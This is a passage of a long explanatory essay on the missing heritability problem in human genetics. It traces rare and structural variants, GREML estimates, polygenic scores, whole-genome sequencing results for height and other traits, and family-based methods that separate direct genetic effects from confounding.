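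Many geneticists in 2009 preferred rare variants, with frequencies below about 0.5%, or low-frequency ones, between 0.5% and 5%. Such variants could have larger effects, and chips designed for common SNPs would hardly register them. A marker captures a share r² of the variance due to a neighbouring variant, where r is the correlation between the two. When their frequencies are very different, r² cannot be high. If an allele has a frequency of 0.5% and the marker's allele has a frequency of 30%, the largest possible r² is:

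(0.005 × 0.7)/(0.3 × 0.995) = 0.012

This is because even if everyone with the rare allele also has the marker's allele, nearly everyone with the marker's allele lacks the rare one. A rare variant that explained 0.5% of the variance would therefore appear to explain at most 0.006% when measured through this marker. Teri Manolio told Maher that associations geneticists had already found might hide such large effects, diluted across the many people who shared the marker.

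Manolio and colleagues estimated that only 20 such variants, each with a frequency of 1% and an odds ratio of three, would account for most of the tendency of type 2 diabetes to run in families. In Risch and Merikangas's model, if the odds ratio is treated as a ratio of risks, one of these variants raises the average risk to a patient's sibling by about 4%, and 20 of them roughly double it. Eighteen common variants with a frequency of 30% and an odds ratio of 1.15 raise it by about 8% in total.

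If rare variants explained the missing heritability, sequencing would reveal them, especially in people at the extremes of a trait. One encouraging result came from Helen Hobbs and Jonathan Cohen, who sequenced the gene ANGPTL4 in about 3,500 people in Dallas and found previously unknown variants with large effects on blood lipids. But finding a rare variant is easier than showing that it affects a disease. The sample required roughly doubles when the variant's frequency halves, and roughly quadruples when the odds ratio moves halfway towards one. When only one or two people in a study have each variant, researchers have to pool the variants of a gene and compare how many cases and controls have any of them. They must then decide which variants to pool, and including a harmless variant or one with the opposite effect weakens the result. *Missing Heritability, Ten Years on* (Kasapi and Stephan,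 2018) reports that the main catalogue of association studies contained no rare alleles in 2008.

### Structural variants and interactions

Structural variants are deletions, duplications and rearrangements of longer stretches of DNA. Many chips measured them poorly, and some of these variants had very large effects. A deletion of three million base pairs on chromosome 22, for example, occurs in about 1% of people with schizophrenia and 0.025% of the population, and multiplies the odds of the disease by about 40. If structural variants accounted for the gap, better methods of detecting them would find many associations that the SNPs had missed. Mark McCarthy, a diabetes geneticist, expected an answer within six months to a year.

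There were two reasons to doubt that structural variants explained the missing heritability. The large variants that researchers could already detect were too rare to account for much of it, as the geneticist David Goldstein argued, so the explanation depended on smaller ones that they could not yet detect. Also, many of the most damaging structural variants are new mutations, absent from both parents. These can cause disease without making patients resemble their parents or, usually, their siblings, so they are a poor explanation for a gap calculated from the resemblance between relatives.

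Interactions between genes could also leave effects undetected. In Maher's illustration, each of two alleles adds one centimetre to height by itself, but together they add five. A study that tests one variant at a time measures only the average effect of each. Testing pairs is difficult because a million variants form 500 billion pairs, and the same correction for multiple testing lowers the significance threshold to 1 in 10 trillion. But strongly interacting genes can still have large average effects, as the sweet pea example shows, so interactions alone do not make genes undetectable.

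Interactions between genes might matter more by inflating estimates of the heritability to be explained. Suppose that additive effects account for 40% of a trait's variance, interactions between pairs of genes for 20%, and environments that twins do not share for the rest. Identical twins share all their gene combinations, so their correlation is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Fraternal twins share half of the additive variance but, on average, only a quarter of the variance from pairs, so their correlation is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. Doubling the difference, a standard way to estimate heritability from twins, gives 0.7. A geneticist who took this for the additive heritability would look for 70% of the variance when association studies could find at most 40%. One sign of such interactions would be a correlation between identical twins more than twice that between fraternal twins.

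### Inflated estimates from families

Relatives also share homes, diets and schools. Twin studies account for this by assuming that identical twins' environments are no more similar than fraternal twins' environments. If identical twins are treated more alike, every percentage point this adds to their correlation adds two points to the estimated heritability. Part of the missing heritability would then be due to overestimates in twin studies, not to undiscovered variants. If this explanation is right, methods that do not depend on the assumption should give lower estimates.

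One such method, already available, compares siblings who share different amounts of DNA. Brothers and sisters share half of their DNA on average, but the share varies by chance, and in one large study it ranged from 37% to 62%. If siblings who share more DNA are also more alike in height, the extra similarity is hard to attribute to upbringing, since all the pairs grew up as siblings. Visscher and his colleagues used this relationship in 2006 to estimate the heritability of height at 80%, in line with the traditional figure. Manolio and colleagues took this as evidence that the family estimates were sound, at least for height. They added that in animals, estimates from pedigrees agree well with how much a trait changes under selective breeding.

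The evidence from siblings was less firm than the agreement suggests, because most pairs share close to half of their DNA, and measuring the effect of small differences in sharing precisely takes a very large number of pairs. The sibling evidence also covered only height. The heritabilities Maher quotes for schizophrenia (more than 80%) and autism (more than 90%) came from comparisons of identical and fraternal twins, so they depended on the assumption in question.

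## Where the missing heritability was found, 2010 to 2026

The missing heritability might have come from common variants with effects too small to detect individually. Geneticists could wait for larger samples to find these variants, or they could measure the combined effect of all the variants on a genotyping chip without identifying which ones mattered. Two methods of measuring the combined effect both showed that common variants explained far more of the variance than the statistically significant ones alone. Identifying the individual variants has taken much longer and is far from complete for most traits.

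### Polygenic scores

A polygenic score adds up a person's alleles and weights each by its estimated effect:

score = Σⱼ bⱼxⱼ

Here xⱼ is the number of copies of an allele the person has at SNP j, and bⱼ is the effect per copy estimated by an association study (for a disease, the log odds ratio). Researchers estimate the effects in one sample and calculate the scores in another, because chance makes a score look more accurate than it is in the people whose data produced it.

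In *Common polygenic variation contributes to risk of schizophrenia* (2009), Purcell, Wray and colleagues in the International Schizophrenia Consortium compared 3,322 patients with 3,587 controls. A standard genome-wide association study found one significant region, a stretch of chromosome 6 with many immune genes. The consortium then tried a much looser threshold. It estimated the effects of 74,062 roughly independent SNPs in the men, and used the 37,655 with p < 0.5 to score the women. About 37,031 would have passed by chance if none affected schizophrenia, so passing was hardly evidence that a SNP mattered. Yet the women with schizophrenia had clearly higher scores than the women without it (p = 9 × 10⁻¹⁹), and the score explained about 3% of the variance in who had the disease.

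The score also became more accurate as the threshold was loosened, so SNPs with high p-values must have contained useful information. Differences in ancestry could have produced a similar result, but the pattern held when the consortium estimated the effects in the British Isles and tested the score in Sweden, Portugal and Bulgaria. The score explained 3.2% and 2.3% of the variance in two further samples of European ancestry. It explained only 0.4% in African Americans, as one would expect if many of the SNPs were markers for nearby causal variants, because the correlations between markers and variants differ between populations.

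A score can explain very little even when its SNPs explain a lot. Each estimated effect contains a random error, and the errors add noise to the score. If M independent SNPs together explain a share h² of the variance, and researchers estimate their effects in N people, the score explains on average about:

R² = h²/(1 + M/(Nh²))

For example, suppose 60,000 SNPs explain 45% of the variance in a trait. A score based on 4,000 people would explain 1.3%, one based on 100,000 people 19%, and one based on a million people 40%.

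Purcell and colleagues estimated the total for schizophrenia by simulating many possible sets of genetic effects and keeping those that reproduced the score's accuracy at each threshold. In all of these sets, the measured SNPs accounted for 32% to 36% of the variation in liability, the underlying tendency to develop the disease. A simulation with only 100 relevant variants, each raising risk by 20% to 50%, did not reproduce this pattern. Most of those variants would already have entered the score at p < 0.01, and adding more SNPs would have made it less accurate.

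The successful simulations differed greatly in how many SNPs affected the disease. In one, 6.25% of the SNPs each raised risk by 5% per copy, and in another, all of them raised it, by an average of 1.2% per copy. So the consortium could estimate how much common variants contributed to schizophrenia without knowing how many contributed, or which. It also warned that the score was of little use for predicting whether a particular person would develop the disease.

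### Comparing unrelated people

*Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height* (Yang, Benyamin and colleagues, 2010) compared pairs of strangers, whereas twin studies compare pairs of people whose relationship is known. Some pairs of strangers share slightly more alleles than others by chance, and if SNPs affect height, those pairs should be slightly more alike in height. The method later became known as GREML (genomic relatedness restricted maximum likelihood).

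It starts from a measure of how similar two people, i and k, are across M SNPs:

Aᵢₖ = (1/M) Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − 2pⱼ)(xₖⱼ − 2pⱼ)/[2pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

Here xᵢⱼ is the number of copies of an allele that person i has at SNP j, and pⱼ is the allele's frequency. People have 2pⱼ copies on average, so a SNP increases A if both people have more copies than average or both have fewer, and decreases it if one has more and the other fewer. Dividing by 2pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), the variance of the number of copies, puts all SNPs on the same scale. A is about 0 for two random people from the population and about 0.5 for siblings.

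The model treats each person's height, measured from the average, as a sum of SNP effects plus a remainder:

yᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼuⱼ + eᵢ

where zᵢⱼ is the number of copies on that common scale, (xᵢⱼ − 2pⱼ)/√[2pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)], and uⱼ is the effect of SNP j. With 294,831 SNPs and 3,925 people, Yang and colleagues could not have estimated each effect reliably. They assumed instead that the effects were random draws from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a variance of V_G/M, so that all the SNPs together contribute a variance of V_G. Under this assumption, the effects of different SNPs are independent and cancel out on average when one multiplies the heights of two people. Only the products of each SNP's effect with itself remain, and these add up to:

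covariance of yᵢ and yₖ = V_G × Aᵢₖ

The more similar two people's SNPs are, the more similar their heights should be, and V_G determines how strong this relationship is. A computer finds the values of V_G and the remaining variance, V_E, that best fit the heights of everyone in the sample. SNP heritability is V_G/(V_G + V_E).

Yang and colleagues excluded one person from each pair whose relatedness (A) exceeded 0.025, roughly that of cousins two or three times removed, because the shared environments of close relatives would have inflated the heritability estimate. From the remaining 3,925 people, they estimated that height had an SNP heritability of 45%, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. The 50 or so variants then known to be associated with height explained about 5% of its variance.

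A simpler calculation in the same paper shows how small the differences behind this estimate are. If heights have a total variance of V_P, the expected squared difference between two people is:

expected (yᵢ − yₖ)² = 2V_P − 2V_G × Aᵢₖ

Yang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the squared differences and got an intercept of 1.98 and a slope of −1.01. Halving their absolute values gives V_P = 0.99 and V_G = 0.505, or an SNP heritability of 51%, close to the main estimate. The expected squared difference is 1.98 for a pair with A = 0 and 1.96 for a pair with A = 0.02. This 1% difference is too small to detect in a few hundred pairs, but 3,925 people form 7.7 million pairs.

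Other researchers obtained similar results. *Methodological Considerations in Estimation of Phenotype Heritability Using Genome-Wide SNP Data* reports an estimate of 44.7% for height in 14,419 African Americans, though it raises the concern that distant relatives left in a sample might bias such estimates. *Ubiquitous Polygenicity of Human Complex Traits* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2013) reports that, in studies of European populations, common SNPs captured 30% to 50% of the heritability of height, body mass index (BMI), schizophrenia and rheumatoid arthritis.

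For height, this left a gap between 45% and the traditional 80%. Yang and colleagues attributed the gap to variants that correlated only weakly with the SNPs on the chip. Correcting for the imperfect correlation raised the estimate to 54% if the relevant variants were as common as those SNPs, and to 84% (with a standard error of 16 points) if they all had frequencies below 10%. They also simulated a trait with a true heritability of 80% and 2,000 relevant variants, all with frequencies below 10%. When they left these variants out of the data, as a chip would, the uncorrected estimate was 43%, close to the 45% they had found for height. This did not prove that rarer variants were the reason for the gap.

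### A total without locations

GREML does not show where the variance comes from. A is an average over all the SNPs, and the model uses only this average to predict how similar two people will be. Randomly reassigning the effects to different SNPs would not change the expected estimate. The number of relevant variants also makes little difference. When Yang and colleagues simulated traits with a true heritability of 50%, the average estimate was 51% with either 2,000 or 3,000 relevant variants.

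Researchers can roughly locate the variance by calculating a separate A for each chromosome and estimating how much variance each chromosome explains. Yang and colleagues (2011) did this in 11,586 people and found that the variance in height each chromosome explained was proportional to its length. Chromosome 1, for example, has about 8% of the genome, so it should explain about 8% of the variance due to SNPs. If a few genes had accounted for most of the variance, their chromosomes would have explained much more than their share. SNPs in or near genes explained more than SNPs between genes, but the variance was spread across the genome.

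Young (2019), in *Solving the missing heritability problem*, calls estimates of this kind an intermediate step. He thinks the "deepest" solution would be to identify all the relevant variants and measure how much variance they explain.

### Height in 5.4 million people

Finding the variants required larger association studies. In a sample of over 180,000 people, researchers found 180 loci for height, which together explained just over 10% of the variance. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that no single locus explained more than 0.11%. The researchers estimated that finding every common variant with an effect of similar size would raise the total to only about 16%. If the GREML estimate was right, most of the heritability came from variants with even smaller effects.

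In *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (2022), Yengo and colleagues tested this with data from 5.4 million people. They found 12,111 independent SNPs associated with height, which together explained 40% of the variance in people of European ancestry. A score that used all of the roughly 1.3 million SNPs in a standard set explained 45%, so the significant SNPs accounted for nearly all the variance that common variants could explain. At least for height in Europeans, the missing common variants existed, as the estimate from 3,925 people had implied.

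On average, each of the 12,111 SNPs explains 0.0033% of the variance in height. An allele with a frequency of 30% would explain that much if each copy added about 0.6 mm. By the earlier formula, a study would need about 1.2 million people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The SNPs fall into 7,209 segments with an average length of about 90,000 base pairs. A typical segment is shorter than the cystic fibrosis gene, but together the segments cover about 21% of the genome, or 650 million base pairs. In 1985, the marker for cystic fibrosis had narrowed the location of the disease gene to about 1% of the genome. The associations are denser around genes with a known role in growth, so the segments are informative, but they still leave thousands of places to investigate.

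In people of other ancestries, the 12,111 SNPs explained only about 10% to 20% of the variance. The same regions and genes appeared to matter across ancestries, and the effects were similar. Yengo and colleagues therefore attribute most of the lower accuracy to differences in allele frequencies and in the correlations between neighbouring variants.

### Rare variants and whole genomes

Common variants explained about half of the traditional heritability of height, which left open whether rare variants explained the rest. Adding imputed variants partly answered this, raising the GREML estimate for height from 45% to 56% in 2015, according to Young. But imputation is unreliable for very rare variants, so researchers needed to sequence whole genomes. An early analysis of whole-genome data, released in 2019, estimated the heritability of height at 79%, with a standard error of 9 points. The version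 published in 2022 lowered the estimate to 68%, with a standard error of 10 points. Samples of about 25,000 people were too small to show how much rare variants explained, because two strangers seldom share any particular rare variant.

Young also warned that larger samples might give precise but wrong answers. Two people who share a very rare allele probably inherited it from a recent common ancestor, even if the rest of their DNA looks unrelated. Their families may have lived in the same area, eaten similar food or gone to similar schools. GREML can wrongly attribute the effects of these shared environments to rare variants, and principal components do not capture similarities confined to small groups of people.

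Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the genomes of 347,630 unrelated people of European ancestry from the UK Biobank in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*. The team, mostly from the University of Queensland and the sequencing company Illumina, published the study online in November 2025 and in *Nature* in January 2026. They divided about 40.6 million variants with frequencies above 0.01% into eight groups by frequency and by correlation with neighbouring variants. They estimated a separate variance for each group, to avoid assuming that the effects of rare and common variants follow the same bell curve. To reduce the problem Young described, they adjusted for 240 principal components and for where people were born. Adjusting for birthplace made little difference for most traits, but without it the estimates for education and a test of reasoning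 were clearly too high.

They then estimated pedigree heritability from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same biobank, so that differences in how studies measured a trait would not affect the comparison. Across 34 traits and diseases, the sequenced variants captured an average of 88% of the pedigree heritability. Common variants, with frequencies of at least 1%, accounted for 68 percentage points and rarer ones for 20. Variants outside the protein-coding sequence made up 79% of the rare variants' contribution. Coding variants made up the other 21%, although they were only 0.71% of all the variants analysed.

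These results support the explanation that Kruglyak had not wanted to consider in 2008. Most of the missing heritability came from large numbers of common variants with tiny effects. Rare variants also contributed, as some geneticists had expected, but less than common variants did, and much of their contribution came from parts of the genome that sequencing only the genes would have missed.

The 88% is an average of very different figures, some of them above 100%:

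| Trait | Pedigree heritability | Heritability from whole genomes | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.882 | 0.709 | 80% |
| HDL cholesterol | 0.541 | 0.398 | 74% |
| Educational attainment | 0.409 | 0.347 | 85% |
| BMI | 0.392 | 0.339 | 86% |
| Telomere length | 0.377 | 0.127 | 34% |
| White blood cell count | 0.319 | 0.324 | 102% |
| LDL cholesterol | 0.239 | 0.228 | 95% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.188 | 0.217 | 115% |
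| Number of children | 0.152 | 0.075 | 49% |

For nine of the 34 traits, the share was above 100%, which reflects error in one or both estimates, since genetic variants cannot explain more than the full additive heritability. Dividing the average whole-genome estimate by the average pedigree estimate gives less weight to such ratios and yields 85%. For 25 traits, the two estimates did not differ significantly. Some of those comparisons were imprecise, but for 15 traits the pedigree estimate was precise enough that little heritability can still be missing.

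Wainschtein and colleagues began with 41 traits and kept those with at least weak statistical evidence of a contribution from rare variants. They acknowledge that this selection may have inflated the average contribution of rare variants. For most of the common diseases they examined, they could not distinguish the contribution of rare variants from zero. The study also covered only people of European ancestry, because the UK Biobank has too few people of other ancestries for analyses of rare variants.

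### The heritability still missing

Height is one of the clearest exceptions. Its heritability was 0.88 when estimated from pedigrees and 0.71 when estimated from whole genomes, and both estimates were too precise for chance to explain the difference. The gap is smaller if the whole-genome figure is compared with the twin estimates Young reports, which range from 0.73 to 0.81, and the sequenced variants would account for almost all of the lowest of these. Estimates from relatives may also be too high, particularly for behavioural traits. Even if variants capture a large share of a trait's heritability, this does not prove that they act directly. Young found that GREML overestimates the heritability of education because it includes the effects of relatives' genes on a person's environment.

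Tall people tend to have children with other tall people, which complicates the comparison further. Alleles for tallness therefore occur together more often than they would by chance, and this affects methods differently. An older method estimated the heritability of height from whole genomes at 0.86, compared with 0.71 from GREML. When Wainschtein and colleagues corrected the older method for this pattern of mating, its estimate fell to 0.70.

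Telomere length, the length of the protective ends of chromosomes, had the largest relative gap, 0.13 compared with 0.38. The number of children people had was another exception, but when the team added variants with frequencies below 0.01%, the estimate rose from 0.074 to 0.126, which no longer differed significantly from the pedigree estimate. This is plausible, because selection would keep alleles very rare if they greatly reduced the number of children people had. But the same analysis gave significantly negative heritabilities for many traits. A variance can't be negative, so the model evidently doesn't describe such rare variants well.

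Wainschtein and colleagues suggest several other sources for the remaining 12%. Standard sequencing detects long structural variants poorly, and the version of the human genome they used omits about 8% of the sequence. Interactions between genes may also have inflated the pedigree estimates, despite an attempt to allow for them.

### How much has been mapped

Estimating the combined contribution of 40 million variants is much easier than finding the ones responsible. Wainschtein and colleagues also tested each variant separately in 452,618 people, including the relatives they had left out of the GREML analysis. Across the 34 traits, they found 11,243 associations with common variants and 886 with rare ones. On average, these accounted for 31% of the heritability due to common variants and 11% of that due to rare variants. Together, these averages imply that they had assigned about 23% of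 pedigree heritability to particular loci, whereas all variants together accounted for 88%.

They could map between 1.9% and 56% of common-variant heritability, depending on the trait. At their significance threshold, which was ten times stricter than usual, a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a variant that explains about 0.01% of a trait's variance. Variants with smaller effects contribute to heritability but mostly remain unidentified. Larger samples should find more of them, as they did for height.

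A few rare variants were much easier to find. A small deletion in the gene ASGR1, with a frequency of 0.8%, raises the blood level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase by 1.43 standard deviations per copy. It explains about 3% of the variance (2p(1 − p)a², where p is the frequency and a is the effect per copy), more than any other variant in the study. Forty-one rare variants accounted for more than a third of the rare-variant heritability of LDL cholesterol. Geneticists in 2009 had hoped to find variants like these for many traits, but mapping a similar share for most traits will take much larger samples.

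### Body measurements in 672,976 people

In *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, Hawkes, Wright and colleagues (2026) investigated whether rare variants associated with height, BMI and waist-hip ratio reveal genes that common variants had missed or point to the same ones. They searched for associations in 447,461 people from the UK Biobank and checked them in 225,515 people from All of Us, an American study whose participants have more diverse ancestry.

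One of their findings was a single extra DNA letter in MIRNA497, a gene that helps regulate other genes. Each copy of this variant adds about 3.8 cm to height, but its frequency is only 0.014%, so it explains about 0.01% of the variance, the same as the common allele in the earlier example that adds 1 mm. The two are equally hard to detect in a random sample of the population, but the rare one is more useful for studying how growth works, because its effect is large and few neighbouring variants correlate with it.

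Of 75 associations between height and variants with frequencies below 1%, 97% were within 100,000 base pairs of one of the 12,111 SNPs. Many would be that close by chance, because so many SNPs affect height that 44% of the genome is within that distance of one. But 85% were within 35,000 base pairs, a range that covers only about 21% of the genome. Rare variants therefore tend to affect height in the same regions as common ones. Wainschtein and colleagues found the same tendency across traits, with a median distance of 27,000 base pairs between a rare association and the nearest common one.

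Hawkes and colleagues estimated the heritability of height at 0.74, with 11% of it due to variants with frequencies below 1%. They estimated that these variants contributed close to nothing to the heritability of BMI, whereas Wainschtein and colleagues had found at least weak evidence that they did contribute. Both groups used largely the same people from the UK Biobank, so the disagreement probably comes from their statistical methods rather than from a difference between populations.

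Direct evidence also supported Young's warning. When Hawkes and colleagues divided the variants for height into 17 frequency groups, including extremely rare ones, the estimates added up to a heritability of 100.5%, which would mean that environments and chance have no effect on height. They suspected that differences between subpopulations had inflated the estimates for rare variants. By fitting a curve to the more reliable groups, they estimated that variants with frequencies below 0.01% contribute about 5% of the variance in height.

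### Structural variants

In 2008 McCarthy expected to learn within a year how much structural variants mattered. They were still hard to measure in 2026, because most large studies sequence DNA in short fragments, which often fail to reveal them. Sequencing longer fragments works better but costs too much to use on hundreds of thousands of people.

In *Structural variants contribute substantially to complex trait heritability*, a preprint released in August 2026, Nguyen, Shadrin and colleagues avoided this problem through linkage disequilibrium. They used long-fragment sequences from 145 people of European ancestry to calculate how strongly each structural variant correlated with nearby SNPs. With these correlations, they divided the associations from existing SNP studies between SNPs and structural variants. In simulations, the method recovered the correct division even with a reference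 sample of about this size.

Structural variants accounted for a disproportionate share of heritability in 31 of 105 traits. In these traits they made up less than 0.6% of the variants but accounted for an average of 10% of the heritability due to all the variants analysed. The share ranged from 3.4% to 32% (for type 1 diabetes), and height was near the bottom at 3.7%. A second reference sample confirmed 29 of the 31 results.

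Most of this was not missing heritability, however. The method detects structural variants through their correlation with SNPs, so earlier studies had already counted much of their contribution as coming from SNPs. Allowing structural variants to have larger effects raised the total heritability by a median of only 3.4% across the 31 traits, though by 18.5% for type 1 diabetes. The results matter more for locating the relevant variants, since an association that geneticists have attributed to a SNP may come from a nearby deletion.

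Nguyen and colleagues found that structural variants accounted for a larger share of heritability in traits with more missing heritability. The correlation was 0.90, but it rested on ten traits and combined estimates from different kinds of studies, and they present the connection as a hypothesis. For telomere length, structural variants would still leave most of the gap unexplained. They accounted for about 21% of its estimated heritability from variants. Applying that share to the estimate from Wainschtein and colleagues gives about 0.03 of the total variance, compared with a gap of 0.25. The method misses structural variants that correlate poorly with SNPs, so their real contribution could be larger, but measuring it will require long-fragment sequencing of many more people.

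## What studies of relatives show about behavioural traits

Using whole genomes, Wainschtein and colleagues accounted for about 85% of the pedigree heritability of educational attainment, much the same share as for BMI. This leaves open how much people's own genes affect how long they stay in education, because relatives share homes and neighbourhoods as well as DNA. Strangers with similar genomes also share environments to a lesser extent, so the pedigree and whole-genome estimates may both include the same environmental effects. The problem is probably worse for behaviour than for blood chemistry, because parents, schools and towns shape behaviour more. Geneticists therefore use the randomness of inheritance, since which of a parent's two alleles a child receives doesn't depend on the family's income or address.

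### The twin design

In the simplest model behind twin studies, two things make twins alike: additive genetic effects, which account for a share h² of the variance, and environments that both twins experience, which account for a share c². Fraternal twins share only half of the additive variance, so the correlations should be:

identical twins: r = h² + c²

fraternal twins: r = h²/2 + c²

Doubling the difference gives h². If the correlations for years of schooling were 0.70 and 0.50, h² would be 0.40 and c² would be 0.30. The remaining 0.30 would come from chance, measurement error and environments that twins do not share. According to *Missing Heritability*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, typical estimates for adult IQ were about 60% genetic and 40% unpredictable, with hardly any role for the family home.

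The twin design accounts for the effects of parents and place, because twins of both kinds share them with their co-twin. These effects raise both correlations equally and count towards c². The estimate goes wrong only if something affects the two kinds of twins differently, which is why the assumption of equal environments matters.

The assumption could fail for earnings. Dolan (2026), in *Genes may explain about a third of earnings differences*, describes a study of 44,500 pairs of American twins that attributed nearly a third of the variation in earnings to genetic factors. Same-sex twins tend to work at the same companies, which may have inflated this estimate. Identical twins are always the same sex, and if they follow each other into a company more often than fraternal twins do, the company's pay makes their earnings more alike, and this similarity is wrongly counted as genetic. Similar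 jobs are a problem if one twin got hers because the other recommended her, but not if both got theirs because they are good with numbers, since the jobs are then part of how their genes affect their earnings.

Interactions between genes can also inflate twin estimates of heritability, as the earlier calculation showed, whereas assortative mating, the tendency of similar people to have children together, lowers them. Suppose a trait has a heritability of 0.40 and partners correlate at 0.50 because people choose partners like themselves. The parents' genetic values then correlate at 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. After some generations, fraternal twins share (1 + 0.20)/2, or 60%, of the additive variance instead of 50%. Identical twins then correlate at 0.40 and fraternal twins at 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, so the estimated heritability is 2 × (0.40 − 0.24) = 0.32, below the true 0.40.

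### Associations that are not direct effects

In studies of unrelated people, a variant can predict education without affecting the person who carries it. Geneticists distinguish three main reasons for this.

Population stratification was the problem in the earlier height example, where allele frequencies and environments both differed between regions. It is especially clear for education in the whole-genome data, as the geneticist Sasha Gusev explains in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* (2025). Before adjustment for ancestry or place, the heritability estimates for education and a short test of reasoning ranged from 48% to 61%. Adjusting for principal components reduced them to 40–43%, adjusting for broad geographic clusters to 38–40%, and adjusting for finer clusters to 32–34%. The same adjustments hardly changed the estimate for height. Wainschtein and colleagues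 stopped at 100 clusters, and nobody knows whether that was too few or too many.

With assortative mating, the association reflects real genetic effects, but some of them belong to other variants. Graduates often have children with other graduates, so alleles that promote education tend to occur together, as those for tallness do. When researchers test a single variant, its estimated effect therefore includes some of the effects of the variants that tend to occur with it. Keller (2023), in *Evidence of correlations between human partners based on systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, warns that similarity between partners can bias genetic studies in this way.

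Indirect genetic effects are the effects that other people's genes, usually the parents', have on a person. Parents with alleles that promote education may earn more, own more books or live near better schools, and this can help their children whether or not the children inherit the alleles. Suppose that each copy of an allele adds two days to a person's own schooling, and each copy a parent has adds one day to the child's. On average, the parents of people with an extra copy have one extra copy between them, so the estimate from an ordinary association study will be three days per copy. Because the variance explained is proportional to the square of the effect, the variant will seem to explain 2.25 times as much variance as its direct effect does.

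### Separating direct effects from the rest

One solution is to measure the parents' DNA too. Each parent passes on one of two alleles at a position. The untransmitted allele can be associated with the child's trait only through the environment or through other alleles it is correlated with. *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* explains that researchers can estimate the associations of the transmitted and untransmitted alleles together, then subtract the untransmitted association from the transmitted one. In the example, the direct effect is 3 − 1 = 2 days.

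Another solution is to compare siblings. If two sisters have the same parents, and one has two copies of an allele while the other has one, the difference is due to chance. *Personality Genomics* likens this to random assignment in an experiment. But siblings differ less genetically than strangers do, so a sibling study needs a larger sample to be as precise.

Parents are often missing from genetic databases. *Mendelian imputation of parental genotypes improves estimates of direct genetic effects* presents a method that reconstructs parents' probable genotypes from those of their children. The paper applies it to 39,614 people in the UK Biobank who had at least one genotyped sibling or parent, and compares direct effects with the effects from standard association studies. The genome-wide correlation between the two was 0.739 for educational attainment and 0.490 for cognitive ability, each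 with a standard error of 0.086. If the standard effects were known perfectly, a polygenic score based on them would capture a share of the direct genetic variance equal to the square of this correlation, or about 55% for education and 24% for cognitive ability.

Polygenic scores show the same problem. Young reports that scores predicted 11% to 13% of the variation in educational attainment, but that at least half of this came from indirect effects, stratification and assortative mating. Researchers at King's College London, writing in Technology Networks' *What Polygenic Scores Really Measure Inside Families*, likewise attribute about half of the prediction of educational and cognitive outcomes to differences between families, a proportion that stayed stable between the ages of seven and 26. *Within- and between-family genetic effects on educational achievement* (2026) attributes 10% to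 65% of the prediction to environmental confounding. Family socioeconomic status accounted for 29% to 100% of that confounding, with no clear pattern across ages or school systems.

The London researchers object to calling the between-family part a nuisance. Someone predicting how a child will do at school has no reason to discard information about the family. But anyone testing whether the child's own genes matter has to remove that part, as does anyone comparing embryos of the same parents, because it can't predict differences between them.

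Personality seems to suffer much less from this kind of confounding. Dolan (2026), in *A genome-wide analysis of up to 1.14 million people identified 1,260 loci*, reports that the associations for five broad personality traits held up in comparisons within families. But according to Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five personality*, the common variants together explain only roughly 5% to 15% of the variance, whereas twin studies attribute about 50% to genes. Michel Nivard, one of the researchers, told Live Science that very rare variants may account for some of the difference, and suggested that twins may also rate their personalities as similar for non-genetic reasons.

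### Chance differences in how much DNA siblings share

Association studies miss most variants, so even direct effects do not add up to the total heritability. Sibling regression, which Visscher and his colleagues used for height in 2006, estimates the total from chance differences in how much DNA siblings share. According to *Estimation of indirect genetic effects and heritability under assortative mating*, the proportion varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. If R is the proportion a pair shares, the expected correlation between siblings is:

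r = c² + R × h²

If h² is 0.40 and c² is 0.20, sibling pairs who share 46% of their DNA should correlate at 0.384 and pairs who share 54% at 0.416. The slope of the line through these points is h², the heritability. Siblings inherit long stretches of chromosome whole, so R reflects every variant in those stretches, including rare ones that no study has measured.

The weakness of the method is its imprecision. When the correlation between siblings is modest, the standard error of the slope for n pairs is roughly:

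standard error = 1/(0.04 × √n) = 25/√n

This gives a standard error of about 0.18 for 20,000 pairs, which is too large to be useful for a trait with a heritability of 0.30. Reducing it to 0.05 requires 250,000 pairs. *Phenotypic covariance across the entire spectrum of relatedness for 86 billion pairs* reports large standard errors for every trait in almost 20,000 pairs from the UK Biobank, and therefore combines its results with earlier ones.

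Relatedness disequilibrium regression (RDR), which Young and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies the same idea to other pairs of people. It tests whether people are more alike in a trait when they share more DNA than their parents' relatedness would predict, so it requires DNA from both parents. For example, two pairs of cousins may have parents who are equally related to one another, but one pair may share more DNA by chance. If that pair is also more alike in the trait, family background can't easily explain why. A sample contains many more pairs of this kind than pairs of siblings, so the estimates are more precise.

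Young and colleagues applied RDR to 14 traits in Iceland. They estimated the heritability of height at 55% (standard error 4.4 points), compared with 73% to 81% in twin studies. Sibling regression in Iceland gave 68%, but with a standard error of 9.6 points, so the two Icelandic estimates may differ only by chance. Both methods gave consistently lower estimates than Swedish twin studies across the traits they compared. Differences between Iceland and Sweden could explain some of this gap, though it is hard to see why they would always lower the estimates.

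Sibling regression assumes that siblings do not influence each other in ways that depend on their genes, and its estimates can include the effects of interactions between genes, or between genes and the family environment. RDR relies mostly on people in different families, who share few such interactions, so it comes closer to measuring additive effects alone.

### Half a million pairs of siblings

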